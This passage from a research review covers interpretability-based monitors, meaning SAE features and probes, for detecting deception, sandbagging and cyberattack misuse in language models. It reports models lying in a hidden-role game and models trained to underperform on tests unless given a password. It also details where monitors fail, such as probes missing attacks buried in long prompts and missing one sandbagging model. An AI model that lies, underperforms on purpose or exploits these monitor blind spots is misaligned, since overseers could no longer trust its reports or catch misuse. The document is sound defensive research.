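Their clearest case of a feature beating a probe came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote much better than a probe trained on the faulty labels did, but over all the sentences the two were about equally accurate. A feature learned without labels can't copy the labellers' mistakes, which could help when labels for deception are doubtful.

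*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that a few SAE features clearly separated prompts that told a model to be truthful from prompts that told it to deceive. One feature was active almost only under truthful instructions. But the researchers chose these features because their activity differed most between the two sets of prompts, and the features may detect the instruction rather than the deception.

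### Features described as "deception"

Features described as representing deception can be inactive when a model lies, so searching the descriptions for "deception" may not find useful features for a monitor. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a game where lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win, and all of them lied at least once. It then examined SAE features for Gemma in transcripts that showed clear lies. Features described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples, as were two for falsehoods and misinformation. Only a feature described as "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

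DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the features' descriptions. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for features whose activity differed between responses in which the model made the trade and those in which it refused. These features separated the two groups, but their descriptions concerned topics such as financial transactions and code for executing trades. The features might be just as active on lawful trades, which the experiment did not include.

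The game gave the models a reason to lie but did not train them to lie. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used models with a known, trained behaviour. One team trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to do worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also supplied three harmless models, and a second team had to find the two that were underperforming.

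The second team's deception probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests but missed Oak. They also gave false alarms when models used double negatives or repeated the answer options, habits that the first team had added as distractions. One harmless model looked suspicious only because the team had compared its scores with too few ordinary conversations. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase.

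The researchers looked at SAE features after the game, when they knew the answers. A feature described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on Cedar during the tests than when they gave it the password. But this difference appeared only after they adjusted for Cedar's lower activity in ordinary conversation, and the feature was not among the most active. Its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of underperformance. On the original, harmless Llama model, the most active feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not openly refused anything. Someone could easily have mistaken this feature for a sign of underperformance.

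Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts or favouring Italian food. For 12 versions of Gemma-3-1B, they selected up to 150 features whose activity had risen most compared with the original model, and counted how many had descriptions relevant to the quirk. As a control, they applied each quirk's test to models trained to have the other quirk.

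On prompts unrelated to either quirk, only one of the 12 versions scored above the control's 95th percentile (0.062 against 0.057). If each version had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of 12 independent tests would pass 46% of the time. Prompts on the relevant topic are a better guide for monitoring, since the quirk should appear there. On these, all five submarine versions passed, but only one of the seven Italian-food versions did, and on only one of two measures. The study tested a single SAE with 16,384 features on a small model, so larger dictionaries might do better.

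### Monitors in use

Google uses probes to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) developed them using examples labelled by security experts. When choosing a threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier.

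| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, so a short harmful request hardly changes the result. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. One design went further and relied on the highest-scoring single tokens. It missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Anyone monitoring an SAE feature must also choose how to combine its activity across tokens.

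If 1 message in 100,000 were an attack, about 1 in 770 of the selected probe's alarms on short prompts would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe, which takes little compute, for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. In their tests, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and sent fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model, though the uncertainty was large.

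In another approach, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. The company says its techniques for describing a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

### A selection procedure

This evidence suggests using label-free criteria early, to decide which features deserve attention, and labels at the end, to decide whether any of them works:

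1. Set some labelled examples aside before looking at any features.
2. Use label-free filters to shorten the list.
3. Run the same filters on a random control.
4. Change the input or the activations and check how the remaining features respond.
5. Compare the best features with an ordinary probe, using the other labelled examples.
6. Test the chosen detector once on the examples set aside.

The SAE tool in *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests on models with hidden behaviours, filters features without labels. It keeps the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then removes features for syntax and other low-level patterns, and discards tokens whose active features don't form a coherent group. Such filters depend on the features' descriptions, which can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described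 as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Stability filters can also remove features for rare behaviour, so these scores should be used to rank features for inspection rather than to exclude them.

A researcher can run a control by repeating the search with an unrelated concept, as Szablewski and colleagues did, or with the frozen-encoder SAE of Korznikov and colleagues.

Changing the input is probably the most useful intervention for a monitor. Taylor and colleagues' detection team told models to underperform and checked whether the deception scores rose. The scores did not rise for the model Oak, so the team rightly ignored that probe. A researcher can also reword a message, translate it or add an irrelevant detail, and check that the feature's activity stays the same. Suppressing the feature matters less, because it is more important for a monitor that the feature reliably indicates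 the behaviour than that it causes it.

An ordinary probe may need surprisingly few labels. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that 100 examples per class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. If the probe does better than the chosen SAE features, it should be the detector, and the features can help check what it has learned.

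When nobody has real examples of the behaviour, a researcher can train a copy of the model to show it and use the results as the final test. Szablewski and colleagues found that models that showed a quirk about equally often differed greatly in how easily interpretability methods could find it, depending on how the models had been trained. Their more realistic training method often made the quirk harder to find. This kind of test should therefore include models trained by several methods, and even then it may be easier than the real task.

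### Why the best of thousands looks better than it is

A final test set can't give a fair estimate of accuracy if it was also used to choose the features, because with enough candidates some will do well by luck. Suppose that none of the 73,728 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B is related to deception, and that each has a 50% chance of being active on each of 40 test messages, 20 deceptive and 20 honest. An average feature would classify 20 messages correctly. If the features were independent, the best one would typically get 33 right, an accuracy of 82.5%, but it would be right only about half the time on new messages. Real features overlap and are active much less often, so the numbers would differ, but some features could still do well by luck.

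The same thing happens with mediocre features. A feature that misses 20% of harmful messages has only a 0.12% chance of catching all of 30 examples. Among 1,000 such features, the chance that at least one catches them all is 71%. Someone who picked that feature and applied the earlier calculation would wrongly conclude that its miss rate was below 10%.

Kramár and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect when they trained each probe with 100 seeds. They chose the seed that did best on validation data, but the best seed on the test data often scored much higher than the one they chose. Reporting that higher score would have exaggerated how well their selection method worked, since nobody could have identified that seed before seeing the test results.

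A researcher who does have to choose among $N$ features on the final test set can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence. For a feature that catches all 30 examples, the upper limit on the miss rate then comes from

$$(1-m)^{30} = \frac{0.05}{N}$$

The limit is 28% with 1,000 candidates, 16% with ten, and the original 10% with a single feature chosen beforehand. Filters that never use the test set's labels can therefore make a small test set more informative, even if they rank features imperfectly, as long as they leave at least one good feature on the list.
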